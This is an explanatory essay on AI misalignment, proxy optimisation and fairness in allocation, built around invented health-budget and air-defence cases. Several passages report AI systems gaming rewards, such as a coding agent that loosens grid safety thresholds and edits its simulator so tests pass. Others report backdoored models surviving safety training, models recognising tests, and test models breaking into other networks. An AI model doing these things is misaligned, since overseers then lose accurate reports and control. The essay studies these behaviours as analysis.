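# Cascading failures from misaligned AI: unfair resource allocation and defence systems that escalate

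## The two cases and what misalignment means

An artificial intelligence system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one people intended. The objective is the quantity that builders design or train the system to increase or reduce, such as profit, correct answers or hours of video watched. Optimisation is the search for the action that scores best on that quantity. Most of what people care about can't be measured directly, so builders usually settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as past medical spending for medical need. A system that optimises a proxy hard enough can raise the proxy while the thing it stands for gets worse. If other systems and institutions depend on the result, the damage can spread in a cascade, in which each failure causes further failures.

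People often use two cases, one from health care and one from air defence, to show how misaligned AI could do harm on a large scale. The versions here are invented and simple enough to calculate with.

Suppose a regional health authority uses an allocator, a system that decides who receives a scarce resource or in what order, to spend its yearly treatment budget of €10 million. The authority instructs it to maximise patients treated per euro. Of the 6,000 people waiting, 5,000 live in the city, where a treatment costs €2,000. The other 1,000 live in a mountain valley, where the same treatment costs €5,000 including transport and visiting staff. The allocator's best plan is to treat all 5,000 city patients and nobody from the valley. Treating two-thirds of each queue would reach only 4,000 patients, and the objective doesn't take into account who the patients are or where they live. A year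 later, the valley clinic has lost its nurses because it had no funded patients. A treatment there now costs €7,000, so the valley scores even worse on patients treated per euro.

The second system guards a border. Its designers instruct it to let no attacker through and score it only on how many get through. It could get a perfect score by firing on every contact. No government would accept quite that, so engineers would add limits. But the score would still favour firing on any doubtful contact, because firing can't lower it and holding fire might lower it a lot. One night a cargo plane with a dead transponder, the radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, drifts off its route and over the border. The system fires. Commanders on the other side see a missile launch and a lost aircraft, and they loosen the firing rules on their own automated batteries.

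In both stories, the trouble starts with an incomplete instruction. One omits fairness to the valley, and the other omits the safety of harmless aircraft. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than before. But not every empty clinic or downed aircraft is a case of misalignment.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

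Unlike a misaligned system, an unreliable one has the intended objective but makes errors in pursuing it. In 1991 a software timing error caused an American Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, and 28 soldiers died at Dhahran. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu recall the episode in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Everyone involved wanted the battery to hit the Scud, and it was designed to serve that aim, so the failure was one of reliability.

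A third possibility is that officials knowingly order something unjust or reckless, and the system works correctly and does what they ask. Any of the three possibilities can lead to the same event.

| Fault | The allocator treats nobody from the valley | The battery shoots down the cargo plane |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The authority wanted thrift and fair access, and wrote down only the thrift. | The government wanted to stop attackers and spare everyone else. The designers scored only missed attackers. |
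| Unreliability | The objective includes fair access, but the model misreads the valley's patchy records and estimates almost no need there. | The objective penalises firing on civilians, but the classifier mistakes the plane's radar track for a bomber's. |
| Faithful execution of a bad order | The authority foresees that the valley will lose out, accepts it, and gives the instruction anyway. | The government orders fire on anything that crosses the line, cargo planes included. |

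The faults need different repairs. Better records and a better classifier make the systems more reliable, but they don't correct an objective that lacks a term for fairness or a government's willingness to shoot down cargo planes.

They also need different evidence, but the distinction is awkward because misalignment and faithful execution, as the table defines them, can involve the same code, logs and decisions. They differ in what the officials had in mind, so an investigator would learn more from the meeting minutes than from the software. In real institutions, even the minutes may not settle the question, since some members of the authority may have foreseen what would happen to the valley while others did not ask before the budget passed.

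Brookings' commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI that does exactly what people ask, and illustrates this with a genie who grants wishes as worded. This idea of obedience covers two different cases. The genie is misaligned because the wisher meant something else. An AI that carries out a harmful order as the official intended is not misaligned with that official, who cannot blame the result on a misunderstanding.

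Part of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". CNAS uses it narrowly, for whether a system pursues the goals its operators intend. Others use it more broadly, for whether the system's effects on society are good, and the US Defense Department's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. An allocator ordered to strip the valley of resources is misaligned in the broad sense, since the valley's patients have preferences too. In the narrow sense it is aligned, but with operators whose goals are harmful. The narrow sense is more useful for tracing a fault, if only because it keeps attention on the people who gave the order.

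### How a system comes to have the wrong objective

The table shows the simplest kind of misalignment, in which someone wrote down too little of what they wanted. CNAS describes two less obvious ways in which systems that learn from data can go wrong.

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The paper's example comes from a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, rewarding it when people watching through a camera approved of its attempts. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they approved. An allocator rewarded for each patient could similarly split one course of treatment into three short visits and record them as three patients.

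Goal misgeneralisation is subtler, because the score may be entirely correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the standard demonstration in 2022. They trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. The agent became very good at reaching the coin, but when the experimenters moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, so nothing in training favoured the first.

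The same failure could lead a defence system to shoot down the cargo plane. If every aircraft without a transponder signal in the training data was hostile, a system rewarded for stopping attackers may have learned to stop aircraft without a signal. It can be hard to tell whether such a system has the wrong objective or just guessed wrong about what the plane was. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military autonomy, describes a related problem, in which a targeting algorithm trained in one operational environment gives confident but wrong outputs in another, and treats it simply as unreliability. One way to investigate the difference is to give the battery better information, such as a camera sharp enough to show a cargo airline's livery. If it now holds fire, it had the right objective but too little information. If it identifies the livery and fires anyway because the transponder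 is silent, the objective is wrong. The coin-seeking agent fails in this second way, as it still jumped obstacles just as well after the coin moved.

### Why misalignment is more than a kind of unreliability

CNAS gives three reasons to treat a wrong objective separately from the unreliable equipment that armed forces and hospitals have long dealt with. The reasons are good, though research published earlier the same year slightly weakens two of them.

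First, greater capability can make misalignment worse. A system that fails for lack of skill improves as it gains skill, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets, in the paper's example, only gets better at finding them. The same happens with the allocator. An early version uses average costs for the city and the valley. An upgraded version forecasts each patient's costs more accurately, including the high costs of city patients who need an interpreter or a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, so it now passes over those people too.

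More capability does reduce unreliability, but slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using a definition of reliability borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering: a reliable system behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands small disturbances such as a reworded request, gives confidence estimates that match its success rate, and does limited damage when it fails. Across two years of releases, large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, so a buyer with an erratic system may wait some time for a new model to fix it. The contrast with misalignment, which more capability can make worse, therefore still holds but is weaker.

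The second reason is that testing can miss a wrong objective. The agent would have seemed to work perfectly on any number of levels with the coin on the right. More careful testing does not always help. Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the behaviour survived further safety training. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In some evaluations for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

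Tests also miss unreliability, as the crew at Dhahran found, but an unreliable system usually fails sometimes during testing, and longer tests reveal more failures. A system with the wrong objective can have a perfect record until it meets a situation where that objective and the intended one lead to different actions.

Third, errors from misalignment compound. Suppose an allocator makes 10,000 decisions and misjudges each by €10. If the errors fall at random for or against the valley, most cancel, and the typical net error is €10 times the square root of 10,000, or €1,000. If they all go against the valley, the total is €100,000. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may also work against attempts to correct it, though this applies more to advanced agents than to a scheduling program.

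The sum assumes that random errors are independent, but in AI agents they often are not. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents from 11 families of frontier models, found that on long tasks a capable agent can gradually drift from the sequence of steps that normally works. The drift accumulates, so unreliability can compound too.

A remedy exists for the random kind, however, and it does not touch the other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the error of AI models into two parts:

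error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times has bias but no variance. When researchers averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini in groups, variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias did not change. Voting among copies of a system therefore helps against erratic mistakes but not against a wrong objective that all the copies share. It is little help with missile launches in either case, because launches can't be averaged.

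### Which fault is the more common

Hägele and colleagues built their measure to find out which kind of failure dominates as models grow more capable. They tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, mostly with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the battery is more likely to endanger the cargo plane by behaving erratically than by pursuing the wrong goal.

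Three things limit how far this applies. First, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have the right objective but not know the chemistry. *Capable but Unreliable* interprets consistent failure this way, as a gap in ability. The second and most serious limit is one that Hägele and colleagues raise themselves. They divide bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what people intended. The latter departure was close to nil in their tasks, because exam questions have agreed right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate where people have specified the objective badly, since greater capability shrinks the rest of the error. "Patients treated per euro" and "let no attacker through" are badly specified objectives. Third, the models in the study date from 2025, and later ones are considerably stronger.

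### The system or the people who use it

In autumn 2026 some writers objected that the focus on the inner faults of AI systems was misplaced. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models in internal tests had broken into other companies' networks, and some researchers were talking openly about extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) replied that the most alarming event of the year had happened under direct human supervision. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises the account of anonymous sources, who said that the American military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI.

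Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, written for the newsletter Transformer, points to automation bias as a mechanism. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It undermines the usual safeguard of having a human approve the final decision, because that person approves whatever appears on the screen. Keating suspects it in the ship incident, and also raises overreliance on AI when discussing the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never asked where their data came from, with or without AI. AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. A year earlier, Lauren Kahn argued more generally in Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the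 Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that whether the people who work with a military system can exercise proper judgment matters as much as whether the system itself is free of bias.

Others blame the way companies sell these systems. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that inflated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care, the two domains at issue here, and have made newcomers readier to accept its mistakes. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued much the same in a Guardian op-ed, which Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) excerpts. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts from AI weapons and data centres while executives grow rich. A guest essay in June, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear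 War, but Humans Might* (2026), had already made the same complaint about the fixation on AI that launches nuclear weapons.

People who worry about misalignment concede some of this. CNAS grants that misaligned behaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in use. Institutions also choose which risks to take. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is a human judgment. But automation bias does not explain every recorded incident. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was until OpenAI came forward, according to press reports quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. That harm did not depend on a user trusting the model too much. One can still fault the engineers who ran the test,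 as Biddle more or less does by comparing the incident to a guided missile that veers off course after humans have pressed the button.

*Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, complicates the argument. It claims that people control a system mainly when they design it, and that live supervision cannot reliably rescue a badly built one. On this view, humans are responsible even though the fault is in the machine. This may also fit the case of the valley's patients, who were shut out when somebody chose what to count.

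If the trouble lies mainly in the systems, we should see the same model do similar harm in careful and careless institutions. The harm should continue after operators get better training and more time, and worsen when a stronger model is given the same objective. If the trouble lies mainly in the users, the harm from the same model should vary between hospitals or headquarters depending on how much checking each does. Investigators should also find that people ignored available warnings, and that comparable blunders were about as frequent before AI arrived.

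Hardly anyone has collected the data for such comparisons. Keating points out that CNN's report on the ship leaves unclear how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgment. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying the tools guessed that the work had gone too fast for anyone to set up such monitoring.

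## What happens to values the objective leaves out

The objective "patients treated per euro" has no term for the valley. If the health authority added one, the objective would still omit something else, such as the extra time a patient needs with an interpreter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to drafting a contract. A buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't expect to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't mention rot. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify every term. Designers of AI systems face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified objectives as routine and largely unavoidable. Law and custom help fill the gaps in the buyer's contract, but an allocator has only what its designers gave it.

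Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the best-known warning about what happens next. John, Caldwell and McCoy quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they and a co-author proposed the broader name "proxy failure", meaning that a proxy diverges from the goal without necessarily becoming worthless. Neither the law nor the name specifies when a proxy will fail, or how badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

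### A model with limited resources

The model describes the world as a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something people care about. True utility is a single number for how good the world is overall, and it rises whenever any attribute rises.

Resources are limited. A cost function rises with every attribute, and a state of the world is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a lower bound.

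People can't describe everything they care about to the system, so they give it a proxy that covers some attributes and omits the rest. The system then moves the world from its current state through other possible states, pushing the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose the process had settled while one omitted attribute, say access to care in the valley, was still above its floor. Cutting it slightly would free some resources and leave the proxy score unchanged. Spending those resources on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score. Since a higher score was still possible, the process could not have settled there.

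The argument holds for any method of optimisation, however much people value the omitted attribute and however small the gain from cutting it. Still, the theorem doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one, for instance if the omitted attributes matter little.

### Four attributes and a budget of 100

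Their own example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. The same arithmetic works for the health authority. Let its four attributes be patients treated, speed of treatment, access for the valley and staffing of small clinics, each scored in points:

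utility = patients + speed + access + staffing

patients² + speed² + access² + staffing² ≤ 100

No attribute can fall below zero. Because the attributes are squared, each extra point uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

The authority starts with good rural services and a slow, small treatment programme, at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78). It tells the allocator to maximise patients treated plus speed. If the allocator raises the two together and spends the whole budget throughout, it passes through these states:

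| Patients and speed, each | Access and staffing, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises in every row. True utility also rises at first, so an auditor who checked at the second or third row would have called the proxy a success. By the fifth row, true utility has fallen back to its starting level. In the last step, the proxy gains about 0.6 points while true utility loses 3.4.

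Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using sensitivity, the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on a given attribute. At the start, a unit adds about 0.25 points when spent on treating patients but only about 0.07 when spent on valley access, so moving resources out of the valley helps overall. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a unit adds 0.1 points whichever attribute it is spent on. After that, a unit adds more utility in the valley, but spending it in the city still raises the proxy more.

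Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have prevented the authority's failure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair in their version, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

### How low utility can go

The authority loses about a fifth of its starting utility. The loss stops there because valley access and clinic staffing can't go below zero. The paper's best-known claim, that optimising an incomplete proxy can leave people arbitrarily worse off, comes from Theorem 2, which requires a much lower minimum.

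The condition in Theorem 2 concerns the affordable states that reach at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. For every level, the set of these states must be compact, which here means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or push utility below the chosen level. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that full optimisation takes utility down to that level or below.

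Compactness leads to the loss because it guarantees that, among the states worth at least the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor permits, the system can cut the omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that maximum. Any state with a higher score must be worth less than the chosen level, and a system that optimises to the end will reach such a state.

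The example with squares can't illustrate an unlimited loss, because the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing valley access down to −5 would use up resources instead of freeing them. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the model, uses a constraint that doesn't have this problem. Two attributes, x and y, must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Different floors under y give these results:

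| Floor under y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 lets the proxy gain less than a tenth of a point, and utility falls by almost 100.

How bad the outcome can get therefore depends on which value the objective leaves out. The number of valley patients treated can't fall below zero, although the harm from leaving them untreated can keep growing. The border battery's objective leaves out the harm from escalation, which at its worst is far greater.

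### Objections to the condition

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions.

The condition is too weak to guarantee harm. In the example with x and y, suppose the world starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4, and y can't go below zero. Optimising x alone then raises utility slightly, to about 4.25, even though the condition holds, because the floor limits the loss from y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the floor must be low enough, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. But the popular summary, and to some extent their own introduction, could easily leave a reader thinking that any omission is eventually ruinous.

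The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If utility has such a value, every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. The utility in the example can be compressed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing which states people prefer. Compactness then fails, but optimizing the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner. The condition therefore depends on the scale used for utility as well as on what people want. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because people can worry about the valley without believing in infinite harm.

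Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, the condition guarantees that full optimisation ends in a loss, and it requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. The health authority narrowly meets it, because utility started at 17.6 and could reach at most 17.3 with valley access at zero, by splitting the budget equally among the other three attributes. Losses can also occur when the condition doesn't hold. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, the authority doesn't meet the condition but still ends up at 14.1.

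Neth also complains that the model covers only proxies that omit something, when a proxy could include everything and weigh it badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this case, considering proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy at least leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. They proved that for any such state, however little people like it, some proxy of this type leads there. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

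The authority could make the same mistake if its objective included all four attributes but gave patients and speed four times the weight of access and staffing. The allocator would then settle at about (6.86, 6.86, 1.71, 1.71), where utility is 17.1, below the starting level. With three times the weight, utility would end at 17.9, slightly above the starting level. Adding a term for the valley helps only if the weight is roughly right. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

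### Testing the other assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that every cut frees resources. Real health systems contain waste, which an allocator can cut first without harming anyone, but the trade-off begins once the waste is gone. The model fits less well when an omitted value supports a measured one. If the valley's nurses detect infections before they reach the city's wards, dismissing them reduces the number of treatments the allocator can provide, so its best plan keeps some of the nurses, but only as many as it takes to maximise the city's figures.

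The assumption that utility rises with every attribute matters less because, as Neth points out, the proof of Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rises with the attributes it covers. The theorem therefore also applies when people care about one thing and measure another that usually accompanies it. The two may stop occurring together once a system starts moving resources from one to the other.

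Most of the practical doubt is about the assumption that optimisation runs to the end. The theorems describe where the process finishes but not how long it takes. An allocator that stopped before the fifth row of the table would have left the authority better off.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a more general version of this point, which they call Goldilocks' law. They limit how far a system can move from a default way of behaving. If some of the equally sensible defaults turn out better than others, then some proxy, optimised at some strength, does better than the starting point, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. The proof doesn't give designers a way to find that strength.

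In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic about full-strength optimisation. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get a change accepted. The researchers argue that ruling out all such failures in advance would take an impractical amount of information. However, their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at most about others in the same group. People generalise far more than that, and AI models may too. The researchers also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers could usually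 fix the objective.

Whether a proxy survives heavy optimisation also depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For example, the authority might rank 10,000 treatment programmes by estimated benefit and fund the top ten. If the estimates are all slightly off, the top ten will still be good programmes. But if a few estimates contain a misplaced decimal point, the programmes with those errors may fill most of the top ten, and choosing more strictly won't help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors and optimisation remains useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign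 Goodhart's law* (2025) instead defines the benign case as one in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions, one of which is to limit side effects by making the system hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a gain in true utility, because the omitted attributes haven't changed.

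For the health authority, this prevents the loss but also any improvement. With access and staffing fixed at 6.78, only 8 units of the budget remain for patients and speed, and (2, 2) is already the best way to spend them. Utility stays at 17.6 and never reaches 20. If the authority had started with unspent resources, say at (1, 1, 6.78, 6.78), the allocator could safely have raised utility from 15.6 to 17.6. The harder problem is knowing what to hold constant, since a proxy was used because nobody could list everything that matters.

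The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the state changes. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either give the system a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between reviews a system might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't sacrifice omitted attributes without gaining something in return.

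Under that assumption, Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing the proxy, which is to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state. Any gain in the proxy near that state is then also a gain in utility. At the start, the most sensitive attributes are patients treated and speed, the two the authority chose. Its mistake was to keep the same proxy after the state reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where the four sensitivities become equal and the guarantee no longer holds.

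The two remedies also work together. If the system trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes, holds the others constant and gets a new pair at each review, it converges on the best possible state. The authority could first let the allocator trade the number of patients treated against valley access until both reach 5, then do the same with speed and clinic staffing.

This is demanding for reviewers, who must know the state of all four attributes and how much each matters, and must review often enough to keep up with changes. The system must also not interfere with their revisions. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. The objection is strong when the omitted value is hard to measure, but weaker when people could measure each attribute and just can't fit them all into one objective, a limit the model also includes.

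Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", which means using the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and trying to build a better one. It requires only a sense of whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to judge. Around the peak in the table, utility goes from 19.7 to 20 to 19.5, a change that noisy data could easily hide. The damage may also appear late, as when the valley's nurses leave a year after the funding decision, and officials may blame it on something else.

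Some experimental evidence suggests that revision helps. Developers often build a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train a language model to score well on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations that repeated this cycle, using a "gold-standard" reward model to represent people's true preferences. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual revision would be enough to avert a catastrophe with much more capable systems.

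## Equity in allocation and how an efficient allocator gives it up

A health authority has to decide what fairness means before it can add fairness to its allocator's objective. Efficiency, which is easier to define, means getting the most total benefit from a given supply, whoever receives it. Equity means distributing benefits and burdens fairly among people or groups, but no single measure of it is generally accepted. Three rules cover most of the range of measures that economists and engineers use.

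### Three rules and two districts

Suppose an authority has a budget of 100 to spend in two districts. One unit of benefit, say a year of healthy life, costs 1 in district A and 2 in district B, where patients live far from a hospital. If a and b are the benefits in the two districts, the authority can afford any combination that satisfies

a + 2b ≤ 100

| Rule | What the allocator maximises | Benefit in A | Benefit in B | Total |
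|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | a + b | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Proportional fairness | a × b | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Greatest minimum benefit (max-min fairness) | the smaller of a and b | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Under the total-benefit rule, B gets nothing, because a unit of money buys a full year in A and half a year in B, however much the authority has already spent in A. Even if a year in B cost 1.01, the whole budget would still go to A, although giving each district 49.75 years would lower the total by only half a per cent. The objective doesn't include B's share, so that share falls to its minimum, as the theorem on omitted values predicts. Real districts often fare better, because the sickest patients in B may gain more from treatment than the last few patients in A. The allocator then treats people in B until an extra unit of money buys the same benefit in both places.

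An allocation is proportionally fair if no change within the budget would make the districts' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses. Moving from (50, 25) to (100, 0) would raise A's benefit by 100 per cent and cut B's by 100 per cent, so the changes cancel. Moving to equal benefits would cut A's benefit by a third and raise B's by a third, which also cancels. In this example, the rule splits the budget equally between the districts. The mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 from axioms about how two people should settle a bargain. Engineers use it to share bandwidth and time traffic signals, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020).

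Max-min fairness, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the smallest benefit as large as possible. Here that means giving B two-thirds of the budget. But the answer depends on how the authority decides who is worst off. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) compares each party's benefit with the most it could have had if the allocator had served nobody else. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so the fair allocation gives each district half of its own maximum. The result is (50, 25), the same as under proportional fairness. B's benefit is a quarter lower than when the authority compares the two benefits directly.

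### One formula for all three

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, reduce the choice of rule to the choice of one number, α (alpha), which measures aversion to inequality. If u is one party's benefit, the allocator maximises the sum over all parties of

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so log u takes its place. This family of rules is called alpha-fairness.

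With α = 0, the sum is the total benefit. With α = 1, the allocator maximises the sum of the logarithms, which is the same as maximising the product and gives proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness. This is because an extra unit of benefit for someone who already has u adds u^(−α) to the sum. When α is 0, a unit adds 1 for everyone. When α is 1, it counts twice as much for a person who has half as much, and when α is 2, four times as much. At very high values of α, only the worst-off person affects the decision.

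In the two districts, the best allocation is the one at which an extra unit of money adds the same amount to the sum in either place. That happens when

a / b = 2^(1/α)

With an α of 0.5, A's benefit is 66.7, four times B's 16.7, and the total is 83.3. With an α of 2, A gets 41.4 and B gets 29.3, for a total of 70.7. The authority cannot determine from the data which α to use.

### The price of fairness

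Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis had introduced the "price of fairness" in 2011. It is the share of the greatest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

price of fairness = (greatest total − total under the fair rule) / greatest total

Proportional fairness reduces the two districts' total benefit by 25 per cent, and max-min fairness reduces it by 33.3 per cent. The 2012 paper also defines a "price of efficiency", the share of its best possible benefit that the worst-off party loses. Under the total-benefit rule this loss is 100 per cent, since B could have had 33.3 and gets nothing. Under proportional fairness it is 25 per cent.

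For two parties with equal maximum benefits, Cao and colleagues proved that proportional fairness reduces the total benefit by at most 6.7 per cent, improving on the earlier bound of 8.6 per cent. The limit for max-min fairness is 11.1 per cent. The two districts lose much more because their maximum benefits differ. When one party could gain twice as much as the other, the limit for proportional fairness is 25 per cent under the formula from Bertsimas and colleagues, and the two districts lose exactly that much.

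The limits also rise with the number of parties. With equal maximum benefits, four parties can lose up to 25 per cent under proportional fairness and 36 per cent under max-min fairness. For a hundred parties, the figures are 81 and 96 per cent. Losses that large occur only when some parties use up resources that could have served many others, as when one message crosses every link of a network and each link could have carried a separate message. Typical losses can be far smaller. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which, under restrictive assumptions, max-min fair allocation comes close to the greatest possible total as the problem grows.

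Bertsimas and colleagues also used real data to measure how much efficiency a fair allocation loses. When bad weather reduced the number of take-off and landing slots, the US Federal Aviation Administration shared them out by original schedule, which airlines regarded as fair. For two days of severe weather, with about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports, the researchers calculated how much delay other allocations would have saved.

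On 13 May 2005, the most efficient plan would have saved 4,230 minutes of flight delay, including 2,250 for one airline and none for another. A max-min plan would have saved each airline 967.5 minutes, or 3,870 in all, which is 8.5 per cent less. On 27 July 2006, the most efficient plan would have left two of the four airlines with no saving, and equal savings would have reduced the total by 5.6 per cent. So an allocator may gain very little efficiency by excluding someone completely.

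But that conclusion depends on what the allocator counts. When the researchers counted passengers' delay instead of flights' delay, the price of max-min fairness rose to about 31 per cent on the first day and 27 per cent on the second. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so a minute saved on their flights removed more passenger delay.

### How accuracy widens the gap when places are few

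So far the allocator has known exactly what each district would gain. Many real allocators have to estimate people's need, rank them by the estimate and serve them from the top until the places run out. It seems natural that a more accurate ranking would be a fairer one. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, found that when places are scarce, greater accuracy increases the ratio between two groups' chances of getting one. For high cut-offs,

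D ∝ exp(t · ρ · Δ)

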